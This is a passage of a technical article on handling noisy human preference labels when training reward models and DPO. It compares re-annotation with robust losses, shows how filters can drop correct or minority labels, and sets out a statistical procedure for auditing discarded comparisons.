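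The simulated human was therefore never wrong by the standard of the test. Real labelers with a 20% noise rate would get about 1,900 of the 9,700 labels wrong, and the method would count each mistake four times. They might do worse, since the method sends them the hardest comparisons.

Xu and colleagues say they flipped the labels for a related reason. Errors in the public labels tend to fall on the comparisons that the method selects for people, and would spread in later rounds. They considered this an unfair penalty, because labelers with less work should make fewer mistakes. A lighter workload may reduce slips, but it wouldn't help much when a question is hard or people want different things.

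The altered labels are also easier for a reward model to predict, because another reward model helped produce them. An accuracy of 89.6% therefore doesn't mean the method predicts real people's choices that well.

The win rates are better evidence, because a different AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the trained models' responses directly. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO on each set of labels and measured how often it beat the same model before DPO:

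| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All public labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All public labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

*RLTHF* reports that its method beat full human annotation, but the comparison is with the flipped labels. On HH-RLHF, the method led by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error for a test with 4,000 prompts. Differences between training runs would add uncertainty.

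The last two rows may be more useful to a team that already has human labels. Flipping a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels raised the win rate by 4.7 points without any new judgments. On TL;DR the gain was only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance.

### Human judgment in a large dataset

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers paid people to judge comparisons. The researchers collected 40 million public comparisons and trained their main reward models on the 26 million that passed a two-stage selection process.

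The first stage covered fewer than a million comparisons in eight rounds. People checked one set of labels, called gold, and AI judges produced a larger set, called silver. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved eight new comparisons similar to it. If the model got it right and gave the correct answer probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three when p is 0.7. AI judges labeled the new comparisons after seeing similar ones that people had labeled.

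In the second stage, the researchers collected no new human judgments. They used the best reward model from the first stage to check the remaining comparisons. Where it contradicted a label, AI judges decided, again guided by human-labeled examples. A second reward model, trained only on labels that people had checked, helped filter the results.

To test the value of this work, the researchers trained reward models on differently curated versions of the same data and compared their average benchmark scores:

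| Data | At the start | After eight rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncurated | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated by AI judges and a reward model | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |

Human guidance added almost 5 points over automatic curation. The gap grew to 8.5 points when the researchers also flipped and reused rejected labels.

Good curation also reduced the amount of data needed. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated comparisons, less than 2% of an early version of the dataset, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B also did better when trained with the new reward model, averaging 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 when trained with the best earlier one tested.

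In a separate test of a single round, most of the gain came from human curation. The researchers added unverified comparisons to their starting data and curated them in different ways. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points over the starting model. Human curation improved it by 2.3 points, and giving the AI judges similar human-labeled examples added another 0.9.

The 0.1 figure is probably out of date. The early AI judges included models such as GPT-4o, which averaged 70.4 on seven reward model benchmarks. A panel of all the project's judges, including much newer ones, averaged 86.0. Automatic curation with current models would probably do better, especially on mathematics and code.

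### A better judgment or another one

The project's comparison of annotation methods, described earlier, is most directly relevant to re-annotation. When annotators judged the comparisons again without help, the reward model improved by only 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points when they had guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

The same annotators used a different set of comparisons for each method, so that they couldn't remember their earlier answers. Before curation, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points. Differences between the sets could therefore account for all of the 0.4-point gain from judging the comparisons again, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to explain this way.

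The careful judgments must have taken longer, and the researchers didn't compare the methods at equal cost. The project's cost range was 10 to 70 cents per judgment. If every quick judgment cost the minimum and every careful one the maximum, the careful method would cost seven times as much and produce eight times the gain. It would be slightly better value even under these assumptions, which favor quick judgments, but the 0.4 is too uncertain for a firm conclusion.

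Spending the extra money on several quick judgments instead doesn't correct mistakes that people share. If a response contains a plausible false claim about history, five people without a search engine may all believe it, while one person who looks it up will find the mistake.

This advantage probably doesn't extend to questions of taste. Annotators prioritized comparisons with a fairly objective answer, which made up about three quarters of the first stage, and discarded any where they couldn't tell which response was better. The AI-written guidelines also make labels more consistent, but the researchers acknowledge that this approach may not fully capture minority preferences.

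The project provides less evidence about reweighting, because its reward models all used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers note that several other teams had modified the loss or design of an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and that none of the versions with a modified loss beat the original on average. This is weak evidence that better data matters more than a better loss, because it concerns only one family of models and the modifications may not have been meant to handle noisy labels.

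### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a robust preference loss with re-annotation at the same total cost. Researchers who develop robust losses usually compare them with other losses. *PLC-DPO* (2026) introduces a method that corrects labels during training. Its review of recent work on noisy preferences finds that most methods weight, smooth or filter labels, or adjust the score gap that training aims for.

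*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests a robust loss on a task in which a language model writes a reward function from instructions about which patients health workers should prioritize. At high noise, training with the robust loss produced an average reward of up to 500, compared with 400 for ordinary DPO. At low noise, it produced at most 713, compared with 729 for ordinary DPO. The experiment doesn't show whether paying for better labels would have helped more.

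Luo and colleagues come closer by comparing their reweighting method with DPO trained on the labels before any were flipped. That baseline is like a free re-annotation that undoes every added error. With 10–30% of labels flipped, an AI judge still preferred the reweighted model to the baseline. This is encouraging for reweighting, but the original labels also contained errors. Careful re-annotation could have corrected some of them and might have done better than the baseline.

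*When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) compares a robust loss with correct labels for models that process images and text. An automatic verifier, which sometimes made mistakes, ranked the models' answers to produce preference labels:

| Training method | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.5% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' unbiased loss | 52.0% |
| DPO on a selected part of the data | 54.0% |
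| The same part of the data, with correct labels | 54.8% |

Using correct labels gave the best results, but most of the gain came from selecting the data. Correcting the labels on the selected data added only 0.8 points, about the size of the reported margins of error. The correct labels cost nothing because the researchers already knew the answers.

Other studies examine how to make better use of a small labeling budget. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to spread a few labels to other comparisons. It also finds that small models do no better than chance when they label subjective comparisons themselves. Dong and colleagues divide a fixed budget between preferences and true answers, but they don't compare this division with a robust loss.

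A fair experiment would have to give both sides the same money. A robust loss costs almost nothing, so the team using it should be able to spend the savings on new comparisons. For example, researchers could start with 20,000 comparisons that ordinary labelers have each judged once, and spend $2,500 in each of four ways:

1. 5,000 new comparisons with one label each, at 50 cents
2. 5,000 second judgments on randomly chosen old comparisons, at 50 cents
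3. 5,000 second judgments on the most suspicious old comparisons, at 50 cents
4. 1,000 careful judgments, with guidelines and search tools, on the most suspicious old comparisons, at $2.50

They would train on each of the resulting datasets, and on the original one, with both an ordinary and a robust loss. This gives ten combinations for $10,000 in training labels. Comparing them would show whether re-annotation beats a robust loss, and whether the two work better together, as the *RLTHF* results suggest. The labels should contain only mistakes that people made, because artificially flipped labels could favor methods designed for them.

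The test set should come from careful judges who didn't label any of the training data. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the test comparisons, the test set needs about 2,000 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy, or about 5,400 if 20% of the test labels are wrong at random. The researchers would also have to repeat each training run. If scores vary between seeds as much as they did on the sentiment task in *Clean or Annotate*, detecting the same difference would take about nine runs per combination.

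A cheaper version could avoid buying new labels by using the expert and crowd-worker labels already in MultiPref. Researchers could treat one crowd label as the original and reveal the others only when a strategy calls for buying them, much as Chen and colleagues did. This version could also compare a second crowd judgment with an expert one, though not with a judgment from someone who had Skywork's guidelines and search tools.

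## Checking the data that was dropped

A filter's discard pool is the set of comparisons it has removed or given almost no weight. A correct label in the pool has little or no effect on training, and nobody has a reason to look at it again, whereas a wrong label that the filter keeps stays in the training data, where someone may find it. To estimate how many correct labels are in the pool, a team has to have people judge a random sample of it.

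### How filtering reinforces a mistake

Suppose 100 comparisons look alike to a reward model. In 90 of them the better response answers the question, and in 10 the better response refuses, for reasons the model hasn't learned to recognize. All 100 labels are correct. A model trained on them will give the refusal about a 10% probability of being better in each comparison. A filter that drops labels with a probability below 20% will remove all 10 labels that favor refusing. The next model will be trained only on labels that favor answering, and might give the refusal a probability of 1%.

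The team can't detect this problem with validation data filtered the same way. The original model picks the better response in 90% of the comparisons. Removing the refusals from the validation data raises accuracy to 100%, although the model still gets every refusal wrong. On unfiltered data, accuracy would stay at 90%, but the average loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.47 because the new model assigns higher probability to its wrong choices.

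*Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) describes the same loop in classification. Models tend to have large losses on rare classes, so filters discard many examples from those classes. The next model has fewer of these examples to learn from and judges them even less accurately. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for handling label errors on seven medical image datasets and also found that uneven class sizes affect the performance of methods that select labels.

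Preference data can have rare kinds of prompts or rare reasons for preferring one response, but it has no rare classes in this sense, because each label only records which of two responses is better.

### How a correct safety judgment could disappear

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on comparisons in mainstream American English and on versions rewritten to imitate African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the responses were rewritten in the same way, the model preferred "1234".

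Suppose a training set contains the rewritten comparison, with a correct label for the refusal. A filter based on this reward model would count the label as contradicted and might drop it. The next reward model would then have one fewer example of a refusal in this dialect. This is an inference, because Mire and colleagues tested reward models, not filters. But they found very little text resembling the dialect in public preference datasets, so few other labels could correct the mistake.

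The models' average accuracy was about 78% on the original comparisons and 4 points lower on the rewritten ones. If the benchmark's labels are right, a filter that dropped every contradicted label would remove about 22% of correct labels in mainstream English and 26% in the dialect. The true difference could be smaller, because the rule-based rewriting garbled some of the text.

Errors can also make a model too cautious. After the rewriting, another reward model gave the higher score to a response that refused to explain how to "kill the lights" in a room.

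### Whose labels filters remove

Filters that look for careless annotators often remove people with unusual opinions. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods on two datasets whose creators had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the same 350 items for safety. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers. Each method scores annotators, largely by how well they agree with others, and the lowest scorers are candidates for removal.

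With every method the researchers used, removing more than about 5% of annotators eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

The methods failed because most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer will agree with other people fairly often, while an honest person with a minority view will not. In preference data, a labeler who always picks the longer response could pass this kind of filter for the same reason.

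Checking demographics alone may not reveal what a filter has changed. Removing inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority harm verdicts in the PluriHarms data, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. The remaining annotators could therefore look much like the original group and still give stricter verdicts.

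Other filters do affect some groups more than others. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, cites evidence that automatic filters for image-text data disproportionately exclude LGBTQ+ people and older women.

The evidence on dialect is mixed. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave ten reward models the same problems and answers, with the problems written in either standard American English or African American English. Most of the models scored the two versions differently, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the subject. On average, the models favored standard English for algorithm problems and African American English for logic and planning. Mire and colleagues measured something different, how often a model picked the better of two responses, so the two sets of results don't conflict. But Yang's results mean that a team can't predict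 which labels its filter will remove.

Yang also found that rewriting a problem in the dialect changed a language model's training gradient about as much as deleting 15% of the characters. Methods that use gradients to set weights, such as the one from Driss and colleagues, might therefore give too little weight to good labels for text in other dialects if the trusted set contains only standard English. Yang measured gradients for predicting text, though, so nobody has shown this for preference labels.

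### What people found in three discard pools

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project left 14 million of its 40 million comparisons out of the training data for its main models. For an experimental 8-billion-parameter model, the researchers reversed labels in this pool and added the relabeled comparisons to the 26 million curated ones. The average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, with gains on all seven.

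The pool therefore held usable information, because reversing labels that were right about half the time would have taught the model almost nothing. But a higher average score doesn't show that each reversal was correct, and no person checked these labels during the large-scale stage.

The researchers later had people judge random samples of the labels but didn't report how many comparisons the samples included. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of those it had flipped. If the 92% rate held for all 14 million flipped labels, about 1.1 million of them would have been correct before the filter flipped them. The overall rate also doesn't show whether those mistakes are spread evenly or concentrated in a few topics.

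Flipping worked much less well with weaker filters. When the researchers used their older reward models to choose the flips, people agreed with only 57–61% of them. In another test, they compared reward models trained with and without flipped labels after each round of curation. With human guidance, flipping raised the final score from 79.0 to 83.0. Without human guidance, flipping raised it from 74.2 to 74.5 and lowered the score in seven of the nine comparisons. A team should therefore check a sample before it flips a pool, and this also applies to the unchecked flips in *RLTHF*.

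In two other projects, about half of the dropped labels that people could assess were right. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) created comparisons by telling an AI agent to behave better in one conversation than in another. Two AI judges then checked the pairs in turn, and each removed the pairs where it disagreed with the intended label. Six people, in panels of three, assessed 150 pairs, including the ones the AI judges had removed.

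The first AI judge removed 22 wrong labels and 14 right ones, which raised the share of correct labels from 73.3% to 84.2%. The second removed 2 wrong labels and 8 right ones, which raised it by only another 0.4 points. If the researchers had checked only the kept pairs, they would have seen a small improvement but not that 8 of the 10 labels the second judge removed were right.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) describes a similar check on comparisons between grammatical corrections. The filter kept a pair if three AI judges agreed and discarded it if they split 2–1. Four people judged 50 pairs of each kind. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept pairs but only 19 of the discarded ones, so many of the discarded pairs were probably close calls.

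| Project | Dropped labels that were right | Kept labels that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chang and colleagues | 48% (22 of 46) | 85% (88 of 104) |
| *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, where people reached a consensus | 58% (11 of 19) | 77% (24 of 31) |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | at most 8% | 86% |

In all three projects, the kept labels were correct more often than the dropped ones, so the filters helped somewhat. But the share of correct labels in the pool varied so much between projects that a team can't use another project's estimate.

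### Drawing the audit sample

An audit sample is a random sample of comparisons that people judge again, whatever the filter concluded about them. For a discard pool, the procedure is:

1. **Keep the records.** Save each dropped comparison with its original label, the labeler's ID, the filter's score and the version of the filter.
2. **Divide the pool into groups** by topic and by labeler or type of labeler.
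3. **Draw at random within each group.** Picking the comparisons that look most promising would make the pool seem better than it is.
4. **Collect blind judgments**, with the same precautions as for any re-annotation. Hide the filter's verdict as well as the old label, and use kept comparisons as the ordinary ones in the batch.
5. **Compare each new verdict with the old label**, and estimate what share of the pool's labels were right.

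Auditors should not be people whose labels trained the filter, because they might share its mistakes.

Grouping matters because a simple random sample can miss a rare topic. If a pool of 10,000 comparisons includes 50 about medical emergencies, a random sample of 300 will contain 1.5 of them on average and has a 22% chance of containing none.

The same problem affects small groups of labelers. *NUTMEG* (2025) reports simulations in which a minority makes up between 10% and 50% of annotators. When few people judge each item, some items get no judgment from the minority. If the minority is 10% of annotators and three people judge each comparison, 73% of comparisons will have no minority judgment. When each comparison has only one label, a filter that drops a minority judgment removes the only record of the minority's view on that comparison.

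### Estimating how many good labels are in the pool

Suppose a filter has dropped 10,000 comparisons and auditors judge a random sample of 300 of them. They confirm an old label when they choose the same response.

If the auditors confirm none of the 300 sampled labels, the share of good labels in the pool is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 100 good labels. When the true share is s, the chance of finding no good labels in 300 draws is (1 − s)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when s is 1%. This calculation assumes that the auditors make no mistakes. Auditors who are 85% accurate would confirm about 45 labels by accident even if all 300 were wrong.

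Now suppose that they confirm 90 of the 300 labels. The apparent share is 30%, with a 95% interval of 25–35%. Some of those confirmations will be accidental too. If the auditors have accuracy p and their errors are independent of the original labelers' errors, the confirmation rate is

c = sp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

Solving for s gives

s = (c − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.30 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.21

So about 21% of the dropped labels, or 2,100, were right. The correction widens the interval to 14–29%. The estimate would be 17% if the auditors were 80% accurate and 25% if they were 90% accurate. The team can measure the auditors' accuracy by including in the audit some comparisons whose correct labels an expert has checked.

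Only about 55 of the 90 confirmed labels are likely to be right, so the team should not put them all back into training yet. A second auditor could judge all 90 for $45, at 50 cents per judgment. Labels that the second auditor also confirms would be right about 90% of the time.

Auditors would also confirm 30% of the labels if every comparison in the pool were contested and, on each one, 30% of people preferred the response that the old label chose. In that case, none of the labels would be mistakes, and the filter would have removed a minority view.

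Having two auditors judge some of the same comparisons helps separate these cases. As in the pilot, two people who are each 85% accurate will agree on about 75% of comparisons that have correct answers, but on only 58% of those where opinion is split 70:30. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the agreement rate is at most about 10 points, which is usually small enough to tell 75% from 58%. A real pool may contain both kinds of comparison, so the agreement rate could fall in between.

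### Weighting the audited comparisons

If a team audits some groups more heavily than others, it has to correct for this when it estimates the total. It should weight each audited comparison by 1 divided by its chance of selection.

For example, suppose that the pool contains 9,500 ordinary comparisons and 500 about medical safety, and the team audits 150 of each:

| | Ordinary | Medical safety |
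| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped comparisons | 9,500 | 500 |
| Audited | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of selection | 1.6% | 30% |
| Weight of each audited comparison | 63.3 | 3.3 |
| Labels confirmed | 30 (20%) | 90 (60%) |
| Share right, after correcting for auditor errors | 7% | 64% |
| Estimated good labels in the pool | 680 | 320 |

The confirmation rate is 22% with weights, compared with 40% (120 out of 300) without them. About 10% of the pool's labels were correct. Medical comparisons make up 5% of the pool but contain almost a third of its correct labels.

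Uneven sampling makes the overall estimate less precise. The margin of error on the 22% is about 6 points, compared with 5 points for a simple random sample of the same size. But uneven sampling gives the team a useful estimate for the medical group, which would have made up only about 15 comparisons in a simple random sample.

### Auditing the kept data too

Auditing only the dropped comparisons can't show how well the filter works, because the team also needs to know how many wrong labels the filter missed. Suppose the full dataset has 40,000 comparisons and the filter kept 30,000. Auditors judge 300 of the kept comparisons and confirm 240 labels, or 80%. After correcting for auditor errors, the team estimates that about 93% of the kept labels are right.

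If 21% of the 10,000 dropped labels were right, the filter removed about 7,900 wrong labels and 2,100 right ones. It left about 2,100 wrong labels in the training data, so it caught 79% of the errors. If the audit had shown similar shares of correct labels in the kept and dropped data, the filter would have been dropping labels almost at random.

The two samples together also make a validation set that includes comparisons the filter dropped. The team should weight each kept comparison by 100 and each dropped one by about 33, because that is how many comparisons each represents in the full dataset. It should keep the set out of training and use the auditors' verdicts as the labels. In the example with the 10 refusals, this set would have included some of the refusals, and the rising loss on them would have revealed the problem.

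### When to act on the results

It is best to decide what would count as a bad result before the audit starts, since a team that likes its filter may find reasons to ignore one. These triggers are reasonable starting points:

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| Auditors confirm clearly more than half of a group's labels | Restore the group |
| They confirm about half | Leave the group out, or have people judge it again if the topic matters |
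| They confirm far fewer than half | Leave the group out, or consider flipping its labels |
| They confirm far more in one group than in the others | Change the filter |
| Careful auditors find almost no good labels in two audits in a row | Stop regular audits until the filter, the labelers or the prompts change |

The 50% threshold comes from the earlier rule that a label is worth keeping only if it is more likely right than wrong. The team can use the raw confirmation rate because correcting for auditor errors never moves it across 50%. "Clearly" should mean that the whole 95% interval is above 50%, which requires about 60 confirmations in a sample of 100.

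For medical labels, where a mistake might cost 9V, the threshold rises to 90%. The team should have people judge every dropped comparison in the medical group instead of restoring all 500 labels. After the audit, 350 comparisons would remain, and judging each one once would cost $175.

A team should flip dropped labels only in groups that it has audited separately. If only 21% of the dropped labels were right, flipping all of them would raise that to 79%. But in the example with two groups, it would also reverse the medical labels, most of which were correct.

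A simple way to change the filter is to apply it separately to each topic in the preference data. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) reports that correctly labeled examples from a rare class can have higher losses than mislabeled ones from a common class, so a single cutoff can drop correct labels and keep wrong ones. The paper's method adjusts the losses and selects examples separately for each class, as a team could do for each topic. The team should not drop the same share of labels from every topic, though, because some topics have noisier labels.

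The team can also make the filter's decisions reversible. *Robust Learning Under Label Noise With Iterative Noise-Filtering* (2019) proposes starting each round from the full set of original labels, so that a label dropped by mistake can return once the model has improved. This won't help if further training has only raised the model's confidence in its mistake. Labels that two auditors have confirmed should therefore stay in training even if the filter rejects them, unless they belong to the validation set.

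### Is an audit a waste of labels?

If the only goal is to repair individual labels, the money is better spent on new comparisons than on auditing the dropped pool. If the team could already flip the pool's labels and be right 79% of the time, a judgment from an 85% accurate auditor would add only about 0.13V per comparison, while the same judgment on a new comparison would be worth 0.7V. Some dropped comparisons are also useless with any label because both responses are bad, as with many of those that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH-RLHF.

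An audit is useful mainly for what it shows about the comparisons that nobody judged. In the example with two groups, 150 judgments on the medical comparisons would cost $75 and reveal that the filter had removed about 320 correct safety labels. Buying 150 new medical comparisons wouldn't reveal this, and the same filter might drop many of their labels too.

The cost of auditing whether the filter works hardly depends on the size of the pool. A random sample of 300 comparisons gives about the same precision for a pool of 10,000 as for one of 14 million. At 50 cents per judgment, the sample costs $150, so even a large pool is cheap to audit.

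The objection is stronger when the pool is small, the auditors are expensive, or the reason for dropping the comparisons is easy to verify. With only 400 dropped comparisons, a team might as well have people judge all of them or none. If each judgment needs a $10 specialist, 300 would cost $3,000, so it makes sense to audit only the topics where losing a label could be dangerous. And if the filter removed only exact duplicates and known bots, 100 judgments are plenty. Finding no good labels among them would put the share of good labels in the pool below about 3%.
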